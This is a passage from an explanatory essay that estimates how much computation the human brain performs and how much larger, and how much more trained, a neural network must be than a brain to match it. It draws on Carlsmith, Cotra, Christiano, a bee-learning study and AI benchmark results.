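The sum leaves out the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. This may be significant even though synapses outnumber neurons at least a thousandfold, because a model may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whereas a spike reaches each synapse once a second or less. A compact neuron model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how electric currents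 cross a neuron's membrane, take about 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

Learning also takes computation, because it changes the strength of the synapses. Simple rules that adjust a synapse according to the activity on either side of it need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Learning by gradient descent adds about as much computation as running the network takes. Either would fit within the allowance of 100 FLOP per spike, but nobody knows what rule the brain uses, and Carlsmith counted learning among the largest uncertainties.

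The brain's other signals probably add less computation. Neuromodulators act slowly and usually on whole groups of cells, so a model needs fewer operations to track them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also seem to process some information, but they are only about as numerous as neurons. If each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would at most double.

These estimates depend on counting at the right level of detail. Suppose someone who didn't understand computer chips used the same method on Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. One FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴, so the method overstates its capacity by a factor of 200,000. Counting synapses may overstate the brain's capacity in the same way. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to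 use large groups of them to represent the same thing. One analysis found that about ten variables could describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith thought the reasons for an estimate below his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s were stronger than the reasons for one above it.

### Comparing parts of the brain with programs

We can avoid choosing a level of detail by finding a part of the brain whose job a program already does, measuring the program's compute, and scaling up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and he treated each one as signalling edges or movement in one patch of the scene. Detecting either took robot vision programs around 100 calculations. At ten frames a second, the retina's total was 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand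 and a million times larger, depending on whether we compare neurons, weight, energy use or synapses, so its total would be between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict how output cells in animal retinas spike in response to natural images. These networks use roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000, and scaling up from them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large, and predicting a cell's exact spikes may be much harder than performing the cell's function.

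Another estimate starts from the compute used by an image classifier. EfficientNet-B2, a compact classifier, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep pace with them. Scaling this up to the whole brain depends on how much better people are at the task and how much of the brain they use for it. In Carlsmith's middle case, matching people takes 100 times as much compute, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by those fractions of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

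Other choices give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith called the inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also does much more than classify pictures, so there may be no right answer to how much of it a classifier replaces.

### What physics and communication imply

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, a perfectly efficient computer using as much power as the brain could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

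This ceiling is firm only if computing requires erasing information. In principle, a computer can keep enough of its intermediate results to run the whole calculation backwards, and then it needs to erase very little. The limit therefore applies to the brain only if the brain doesn't work this way. It probably doesn't, since a single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the minimum heat from erasing one bit, and engineers have found reversible computers extremely hard to build. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted, though not all, were confident that doing the brain's work would take far fewer FLOP/s than the limit allows.

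Apart from this ceiling, we can infer very little about how much the brain computes from its 20 watts, because we don't know how much energy each of its operations takes. The V100 draws 300 watts to do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain would be 1.5 times as energy-efficient as the chip if it does the equivalent of 10¹³ FLOP/s, 150 times if it does 10¹⁵, and 15,000 times if it does 10¹⁷. All three are consistent with 20 watts, so the brain's low power use doesn't show whether matching it takes a lot of computation or a little.

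Carlsmith discussed communication only briefly. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 moves ten times the first amount to and from its own memory and 300 times the second to other chips. If evolution, relative to human engineers, was no better at computing than at communicating, the brain would do no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts instead compared spikes crossing synapses with the steps supercomputers take when they search a large random network, and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

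Both estimates depend on brains and computers having a similar ratio of data movement to processing, and that ratio has changed over time even among computers. If we compare memory instead, the brain looks much bigger than a V100. At one byte per synapse, just storing its connections would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

### Whether each neuron is a network in itself

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gave a less than 10 percent chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and they allow a substantial chance that the requirement lies between the two figures. The agreement between the methods is also less impressive than it seems, because several of the ranges come from round numbers that Carlsmith picked by judgement.

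The best evidence for a much higher figure concerns single neurons. In the synapse sum, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. But most inputs arrive on dendrites, branching fibres that can produce spikes of their own. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same inputs scattered over several.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complex a neuron is by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron. They fed random signals into the model's synapses and trained the networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. This took a network with seven layers in their 2020 preprint, and five to eight in their 2021 paper. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer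 network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. With one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons, a brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

If thinking depends on all that detail, the gap between brains and networks is far larger than most forecasts assume. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a brain would do as much computation as Grok 4's training run in about three days, rather than the 16,000 years it would take at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Any later estimate proportional to the brain's compute would be two million times higher.

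If thinking doesn't depend on the details of a neuron's behavior that the seven-layer network reproduces, the network only shows how hard it is for one kind of machine to imitate another. Carlsmith gave the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but couldn't do a supercomputer's work.

There are good reasons to favour this second reading. The AI models that have solved open mathematical problems are built from very simple units, so complex neurons can't be necessary for all difficult thinking. Simpler models also capture most of what neurons do. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in the output of a detailed neuron model, and a one-layer network explained 82 percent. They used a different standard of accuracy from Beniaguev's, but the comparison suggests that much of the extra compute goes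 into reproducing the last details.

Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Counting one FLOP for each addition and ten for each threshold-like function, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches uses 1,010 FLOP per update. If the inputs are sorted into ten branches, each with its own function, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so the total can't rise more than about elevenfold.

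This argument assumes that the model processes every input at every step, whereas the synapse sum counts only the spikes that arrive. At one spike per second per synapse, this neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process in the simplest model. Updating 100 dendritic branches would take 1,000 FLOPs every millisecond. Dendrites could therefore raise the lowest estimates a lot, but even then the estimate for the whole brain would be only 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

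Beniaguev's network was also larger than necessary. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that has fewer than ten thousand parameters. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, modeling every neuron in the brain this way needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of the figure from the seven-layer network, but still above Carlsmith's range.

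Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which was to teach a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would show that the neuron can use its complexity. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work. Five years after Carlsmith's report, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider question of which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs as central and unresolved.

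We will use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the central figure, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as the likely range and a smaller chance of 10¹⁸ or more. A network may need more running compute than this to match a brain, which we account for separately with the size factor.

### Copying a brain cell by cell

Some published figures are far higher because they estimate the compute needed to emulate a brain, which is more demanding than matching its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces both a brain's behaviour and the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style convincingly but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it didn't. This difference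 hardly matters for forecasting AI's abilities, because a machine can do a scientist's work without having any particular scientist's memories.

The cost of copying a brain rises steeply with the level of detail:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| The spikes of each neuron | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemicals involved in each cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| Molecules, in real time | 4 × 10²⁹ |
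| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The neuroscientist Henry Markram gave the 4 × 10²⁹ figure in a 2018 talk. The other estimates come from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith reports that they polled a workshop on brain emulation, and that most participants expected emulation to require a level of detail between the first two rows.

Even the first row is a thousand times our central figure, although both are based on spikes. Much of the difference can come from how often the computer updates each synapse. A program that updates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, most of them at synapses where no spike has arrived. The synapse estimate counts only the moments when a spike arrives.

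Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, using simplified neurons, on large clusters of graphics chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the connections between chips, not processing speed. An earlier simulation by Izhikevich didn't have enough memory to store the strengths of all the synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so it recomputed the brain's wiring at every step.

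A lack of data is a more basic obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, simulating its nervous system would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one V100 provides. Models of the worm can now reproduce particular behaviours, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built one that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Researchers still lack many of the measurements needed to set such a model's parameters, and more computing power wouldn't fix that.

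## Estimating how much larger a network must be than a brain

Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough computing power to match the brain given equally good software, which nobody has. Engineers get their software by training, which, as Open Philanthropy explained, turns compute and data into programs that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write. A trained network may use its compute much less efficiently than a brain does, or more efficiently.

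A correct estimate of the brain's compute, based on its synapses and spikes, would have been the same 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 1980 as in 2020, because brains haven't changed. If AI needed exactly as much compute as a brain, those forty years of research on algorithms would not have reduced the amount it needs.

But better algorithms do save compute. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the computer chess champion of 1995, with a program from about twenty years later. By his figures, which Scott Alexander reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the newer program could have won the 1995 title with a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. He also thought extra compute could not realistically bring Fritz up to modern standards.

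In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and used the trend in computer hardware to project when computers would match it. According to Alexander, computers reached that power in 2008, but nobody had a program that could use it to produce human-level AI.

A forecast needs a size factor, which is the compute needed to run a network divided by the compute the brain uses, when the two have equal ability. This factor applies only to the methods of a particular year. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra estimated what AI would need with 2020 algorithms and allowed separately for later improvements.

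We also have to compare the network and the brain at the same working speed. Cotra did this with the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second. If a model uses 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it does the same amount of computation per subjective second as the brain for reading.

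The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the brain was any guide to how large a network must be. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy in completely different ways, and Yudkowsky expected them to use computation just as differently. Holden Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI systematically improved as its power use rose, and if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power of an insect's brain. He thought compute roughly met both conditions. Forecasters have studied other technologies and small animals to find out how closely ability is related to compute.

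### How far human technology lags behind nature

In *How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution*, Christiano compared machines with living things that do similar jobs. He found that the machines typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance. Manufacturing costs differed by a further factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Living thing | Machine | Measure | Machine's performance |
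|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Heart | Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Eye | Camera sensor | Performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Leaf | Solar panel | Share of sunlight converted | Up to 10 times better |
| Plant | Solar panel | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 10,000 times worse |
| Brain | V100 chip | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
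| Brain | V100 chip | Energy used to make it | 10,000 times worse |

The kidney figure in the table comes from comparing power use. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages around 170 watts. Christiano guessed from a kidney's weight that it uses about half a watt, so the machine uses about 340 times as much power. The rounded figure in the table makes the machine look somewhat worse than this, so none of these numbers is precise.

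The camera is harder to assess because its performance has to be measured in several ways. A well-balanced sensor from 2003 used about 10 times as much power as the eye, with a tenth of its resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision, which multiply to a gap of 10,000. Christiano thought this was too generous to the eye, because the measurements used its sharpness at the centre of the visual field, and most of the field is much blurrier. His best guess was about 1,000. To compare manufacturing, he converted prices into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, which makes a $15 phone camera equivalent to 300 kilowatt-hours. The tissue in an eye contains about 0.005 kilowatt-hours. The camera also has about a tenth as many pixels, so each pixel takes roughly 600,000 times as much energy to make.

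Whether a solar panel is more efficient than a plant can depend on what is measured. *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* puts the maximum efficiency of plant cells at 28 percent when they turn sunlight into the molecules that power them. About 9 percent remains after the plant makes sugar, and 3 to 6 percent ends up as energy that a farmer can harvest. A panel that converts 20 percent of sunlight into electricity is less efficient than the plant by the first measure but several times more efficient by the last. At a dollar per watt and five hours of strong sun a day, the panel also needs about 4,000 days to repay its cost, while the fastest-growing water plants can double in half a day.

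Flight fits the general pattern. AI Impacts (2020) found that the best flying animal travels about 200 times as far as the best flying machine on the same amount of energy.

Cotra told Filan that nature's lead over human technology isn't surprising, since a small number of people have worked on cameras for about a century, while eyes have had billions of years to evolve. On this view, network designs are also a young technology, so we should expect them to lag behind the brain by a similar amount.

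But none of the rows measures how much ability a system gets from each FLOP, which is what the size factor concerns. The V100 row measures how many FLOP/s a chip gets from each watt, and a chip that wastes electricity makes AI more expensive without making the network larger. Christiano also had to assume a figure for the brain's FLOP/s to calculate that row.

The sample is also biased towards small gaps. Christiano noted that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless as a medical implant, so nobody tries to build it. And biologists don't understand many of the liver's functions well enough for engineers to attempt a copy.

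A commenter on *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* made a different objection. Organisms have to assemble themselves at ordinary temperatures from materials they can collect, and evolution favours survival and reproduction over efficiency at any one job. Engineers don't have these constraints, so nature's design needn't be a limit that they approach slowly.

The gaps also change quickly, so the table can't give a stable ratio. Christiano estimated that computer chips were about 1,000 times less efficient in 2000 than the V100, and Alexander pointed out that solar power was also several orders of magnitude worse a few decades earlier. Alexander still found the table useful because it suggests that nature's advantage is usually finite and often only a few orders of magnitude.

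### Matching networks to animals

Another approach is to find an animal whose brain does about as much computation as a network, and ask which is more capable. Cotra compared a honeybee with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar uses about as much compute when running as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra judged the two about equally impressive.

By the same method, GPT-3 uses roughly as much compute as a mouse brain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and does about two operations per parameter for each word. At four words a second, it uses about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, about 1/1,200 as many as a human. Scaling down the human brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by that ratio gives about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for the mouse.

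Comparing the abilities of GPT-3 and a mouse is much harder. GPT-3 could write a passable essay but couldn't find food or escape a cat, so whether it ranks above the mouse depends on how much one values language over coping with the physical world. Alexander had the same trouble comparing AlphaStar with a bee, and asked whether to judge them on winning online games or on stinging people.

But even a crude comparison can rule out extreme values. A bee has about a million neurons, so if a network needed a million times as much compute as an equally capable brain, a network with a bee's compute, such as AlphaStar, would be about as capable as a single neuron. AlphaStar was clearly better than that. If a network needed only a millionth as much compute as a brain, AlphaStar should have matched a brain running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times our central figure for a person, but it could only play StarCraft.

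An intern at Open Philanthropy, writing as guicost in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, tried to replace these impressions with a measurement. The study uses a 2004 experiment in which bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others, with a sugar reward behind the one that matched. The bees practised on exact matches for three days. The experimenters then showed them new pictures and rewarded them for choosing one of the same type as the sample, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

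guicost compared the bees with an image classifier that sorted small pictures into five categories with 73 percent accuracy after seeing one example of each. The bees' 60 percent accuracy with four choices would correspond to about 55 percent with five, so the classifier did better, although its pictures may have been easier to tell apart.

The classifier uses about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. Using Carlsmith's method, guicost estimated that a bee's brain does about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. About a third of the brain, which does about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, handles most of the relevant vision and learning. Under the study's assumption that a bee takes five seconds to choose, each choice uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the classifier uses per picture.

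Taken at face value, this gives a size factor of one thousandth. But the five seconds was a guess, and the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. The bee also uses the same part of its brain for many other things, while the classifier can only classify pictures. Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, added that a bee might recognise the right picture and still fly somewhere else. He roughly corrected for such problems with a factor of 50, which would mean networks need a twentieth of the brain's compute.

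The choice of task matters even more than these corrections. By guicost's estimate, people use a few quadrillion times as much compute as a desktop computer to add numbers, a ratio that clearly doesn't apply to intelligence in general. Researchers can make this comparison only on tasks that some network already does well, which favours the network. A fairer test would require one system to do everything a bee does, including flying, finding flowers and getting home.

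### How Cotra reached a factor of ten

Cotra combined this evidence by judgement. She told Filan that she started from the brain's running compute and multiplied it by about 100, because human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. She then divided by about ten, because a transformative model doesn't need all of a person's abilities. Her central estimate is therefore ten times the brain's running compute, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.

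Cotra's reasoning gives a factor of 100 for a network that matches people at everything they can do, and a factor of ten only for a transformative model. The factor is lower because the target is easier, and it assumes no improvement in the networks themselves. An AI could transform the economy while lacking some human skills, particularly if it were superhuman at others.

Cotra spread the estimate over a wide range, and uncertainty about the brain's compute adds to this. Suppose the brain's compute and the size factor could each be wrong by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude, in either direction. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 orders of magnitude. Around a centre of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, that gives a range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁹.

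The number ten is a rough estimate. It is based on the assumption that neural networks are about as far behind nature as other technologies are, and the bee study is weak evidence against that assumption.

### Why the factor could be below one

Artificial networks can do several things that brains can't, or can't do easily. Some reduce the compute needed to run a network, while others mainly help with training.

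An image network can use the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A detector that covers a patch three pixels wide and three high needs nine weights. The network can apply it at a million positions and still store only nine numbers, whereas a brain would need about nine million synapses, because each synapse is fixed in place. Sharing weights therefore saves parameters, and it lets what the network learns in one part of the picture help everywhere else. It doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the network, which still does nine million multiplications.

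Networks also learn from exact gradients, because backpropagation computes them even for weights many layers from the output. A synapse can respond only to the signals that reach it, and many neuroscientists study how such local changes might approximate backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that backpropagation is probably much more efficient than whatever the brain uses. He has pointed out that language models store far more facts than any one person knows, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. If better learning lets each weight contribute more to performance, a network can match a brain with fewer weights and less compute to run.

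This evidence is strongest for factual knowledge. A person's synapses also control a body and interpret what the eyes see, so it isn't fair to compare their total number with the size of a model that mainly handles text. Networks also need far more experience than people, which is evidence that their learning rule isn't better in every respect.

Artificial networks may also have an advantage in long-distance communication. A computer can send a signal from any part of a network to any other, and attention lets a network processing one word draw directly on a word thousands of words away. Long connections in the brain take up space and use energy, so most connections are short, and distant regions may have to pass information through intermediate neurons. Direct communication could save an artificial network some computation, but nobody has measured how much.

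Engineers can also copy a trained network exactly, which spreads the compute used in training over all the copies but doesn't reduce the compute needed to run each one. Copies may also be able to pool what they learn. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes ten copies of a model that spend an hour on different activities, such as reading about trucks and building a sandcastle, and considers whether one model could gain everything they learned, as if it had done all ten activities in turn. This is routine in ordinary training, where many chips process different examples and combine their gradients before updating the shared weights. But if copies learn separately for a long time, their weights drift apart and are harder to merge.

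In response to Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy set out a general argument for a factor of one or less. The argument assumes that researchers always find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available. AI would then match the brain at equal compute if the brain already uses the best algorithm, and with less compute if it doesn't. But the assumption is very strong, and Kosoy doubted part of the reasoning behind it. Karnofsky took Yudkowsky to expect that the first human-level AI would have software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain. He accepted that such software might be possible but wouldn't bet on it appearing within a few decades.

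### What today's parameter counts imply

Cotra converted running compute into a number of parameters by estimating how much compute a model would use per parameter each second. Typical networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass. Cotra based the number of passes per second on the speed of human brains and behavior. Synapses receive a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and the fastest human reactions would need about ten passes a second. These figures gave a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters for a transformative model, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

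*Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on the future of mathematics, puts the largest present networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters. The brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many synapses. These figures are rough, since the leading companies generally don't publish the sizes of their best models. But models in this range already solve research problems in mathematics, so that kind of work evidently doesn't require as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

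We can't get a size factor from parameter counts alone, because a model may generate many tokens before it answers. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does as much computation in one second as a simple trillion-parameter model does in 500 tokens. An hour of a person's thinking then equals 1.8 million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels. If the model does an hour's work as well as the person while reading and writing fewer tokens than that, its size factor on the task is below one. If someone picks the best of 1,000 attempts, the tokens from all 1,000 count toward the model's total.

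This threshold depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, an hour of its computation corresponds to just 18,000 tokens, and many models would exceed that on a difficult problem. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, an hour corresponds to 180 million tokens. The success of present models can therefore mean either that networks use compute very efficiently or that the brain computes less than we assumed. A forecast needs only the product of the brain's FLOP/s and the factor by which a network must exceed it. That product now looks smaller than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, at least for mathematics and programming.

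Progress in algorithms could account for some of the change since 2020. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year, or 729-fold over six years. Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data. If both shrink by the same factor, that factor is the square root of 729, or 27. Cotra's factor of ten for 2020 would then be about 0.4 in 2026. For small models from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han measured separate gains from better data and better designs, which multiply to only about 44. On the same assumption, that would leave Cotra's factor at about 1.5.

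Up to a point, developers can get the same performance from a smaller network by training it on more data. This may explain part of the fall in the size factor, so a forecaster who lowers that factor may need to raise their estimate of how much training data the network needs.

A size factor of about one seems a better central estimate for 2026 than ten, with uncertainty of at least a factor of 100 in either direction. The evidence for the lower figure comes mostly from work with text, and nobody has made a comparable measurement across everything people do, including physical skills. A forecaster who starts from the lower figure would count the same progress twice by also reducing the requirement to account for improvements in model design between 2020 and 2026.

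## Measuring the gap in learning from experience

Even when the size factor is low, the data factor may be high. The data factor is how many times more experience a network needs than a person to learn the same thing. Researchers have measured this difference between networks and brains better than any other, but their estimates range from about 100,000 to well below one, depending on what they count as experience.

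### Counting words

By Mordecki's figures, developers train the largest models on around 10¹³ words or tokens, while a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. Dividing the first by the second gives a data factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

We can check the human range with some arithmetic. Someone who hears or reads 15,000 words a day encounters about 10⁸ words by the age of 18. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025, *More than MACs*), so 15,000 words is 75 minutes of talk. Reaching 10⁹ by the same age would take 150,000 words a day, or twelve and a half hours of nonstop talk. Hardly anyone could take in more than that, so it's hard to get this ratio much below 10,000.

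The word ratio was lower a few years ago. Cotra put GPT-3's training text at about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's practice at about 10,000 lifetimes of play. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. A person who reads four words a second for six hours a day reads about 2.2 billion words in 70 years, about a hundredth as many. Models now train on about 30 times as much text as GPT-3 did, because developers had more compute and chose to use part of it to train on more text. The word ratio therefore depends partly on developers' budgets.

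The ratio also compares learners who end up knowing different things. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer exam questions in law, medicine and chemistry. Nobody learns all of that, so the ratio overstates how much more text a network needs to learn what one person knows. The words also differ in quality. Parents and teachers choose what they say to suit the child, while a lot of web text is repetitive or badly written. Patel and Han found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, which suggests that data quality accounts for some of the gap.

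### What people learn from besides words

Children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, has argued that a young child's eyes take in at least as much data as the largest language models train on. If each of the million fibres in an optic nerve carries about one byte a second, two eyes deliver 2 × 10⁶ bytes a second. An 18-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has then received about 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes. At four bytes per token, the model's 10¹³ training tokens come to 4 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count the person has received about 20 times as much data as the model, so the data factor is one twentieth.

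But most of what reaches the eyes repeats what reached them a moment earlier. If only one byte in a hundred carried new information, the model would have had five times as much data as the child. People born blind learn to talk and reason well without vision, so it can't be the main reason that children need so few words. Vision may still help with other things, such as learning how objects move.

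We could instead count experience at the rate people can use it. Olin-Ammentorp reports that speech carries on the order of ten bits a second, and that people solving a Rubik's cube or playing a video game handle information at about the same rate. In Cotra's terms, a model that reads four words per subjective second takes 2.5 × 10¹² subjective seconds, or about 80,000 years, to read 10¹³ words. The 18-year-old has been awake for about 4 × 10⁸ seconds, so the data factor is about 6,000.

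People also start with senses, drives and a brain layout shaped by evolution, which a randomly initialised network lacks. We could treat evolution as an earlier round of training. A single line of ancestors going back to the first nervous systems, some 600 million years ago, has lived through about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or 8,000 times as much experience as the model gets.

But very little of that experience could have reached us. An animal doesn't pass on its memories, and the genome's 750 megabytes are about a fifty-thousandth of the size of the model's training text, so most of what a model learns from text has no counterpart in the genome. Evolution might still have saved people a great deal of data by giving them a good way to learn. In the lamp example, the rule depends on a hidden selection of 100 switches. Someone who knows what kind of rule it is, which takes only a sentence to state,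 can find the selection from little more than 100 examples. Someone who would accept any rule might have to see nearly all 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements.

A trained model also has a head start. If a user puts three customer complaints in the prompt, each with the department that should handle it, the model will usually pick the right department for a fourth. It does this without any change to its weights. It uses what it learned in training to work out the task from the examples, as an adult does on the first day of a job. If we count only the examples of the new task, the data factor is close to one.

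| What counts as experience | Person | Model | Data factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words met by adulthood | 10⁸ to 10⁹ | 10¹³ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Time at human reading speed | 4 × 10⁸ seconds | 2.5 × 10¹² seconds | 6,000 |
| Raw signals from the eyes | 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 4 × 10¹³ bytes of text | 1/20 |
| Time lived by one line of ancestors | 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds | 2.5 × 10¹² seconds | 1/8,000 |
| Examples of a simple new task | A few | A few | About 1 |

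A forecaster estimating the cost of creating a model should start with the top two rows, because developers have to pay to train it on all that text. The bottom row is a better guide to how quickly a finished model could learn unfamiliar work. The rows for the eyes and the ancestors mainly show that people aren't blank slates. I wouldn't use either as a data factor, because nobody knows what share of the signals or of the ancestors' experience was useful.

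### Giving a network a person's share of experience

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by giving a network about as much experience as a person gets and measuring how well it does. The clearest early success came from video games. In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. It played each game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days without a break. The professional tester who set the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had roughly 460 times as much practice.

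In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues trained a program called EfficientZero on about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 109 percent of the human tester's, and its mean was 194 percent. The mean is less informative because a few very high scores pull it up. EfficientZero did worse than the tester on many of the games, but it performed about as well as DQN while using a five-hundredth as much data.

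EfficientZero needed less data because it did more computation per frame. It learned to predict the result of each move, then searched through imagined continuations before choosing one. This let it use each real frame to learn about many moves it never made. The comparison was in one way unfair to the program, which started from random weights, while the human tester already knew what a ladder or a ball was. Atari games are simple, and success at them doesn't show how much data a general education takes. But within six years, a change of method had cut the data needed for this task from several hundred times what the human used to about the same amount, which is hard to explain if networks are slow learners by nature.

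Language has been harder. In the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by early adolescence. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Trained on 100 million words, it picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 percent of the time, close to the rate at which individual people agree with the answer key. On a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people, it scored about 58 percent, where guessing would score 50.

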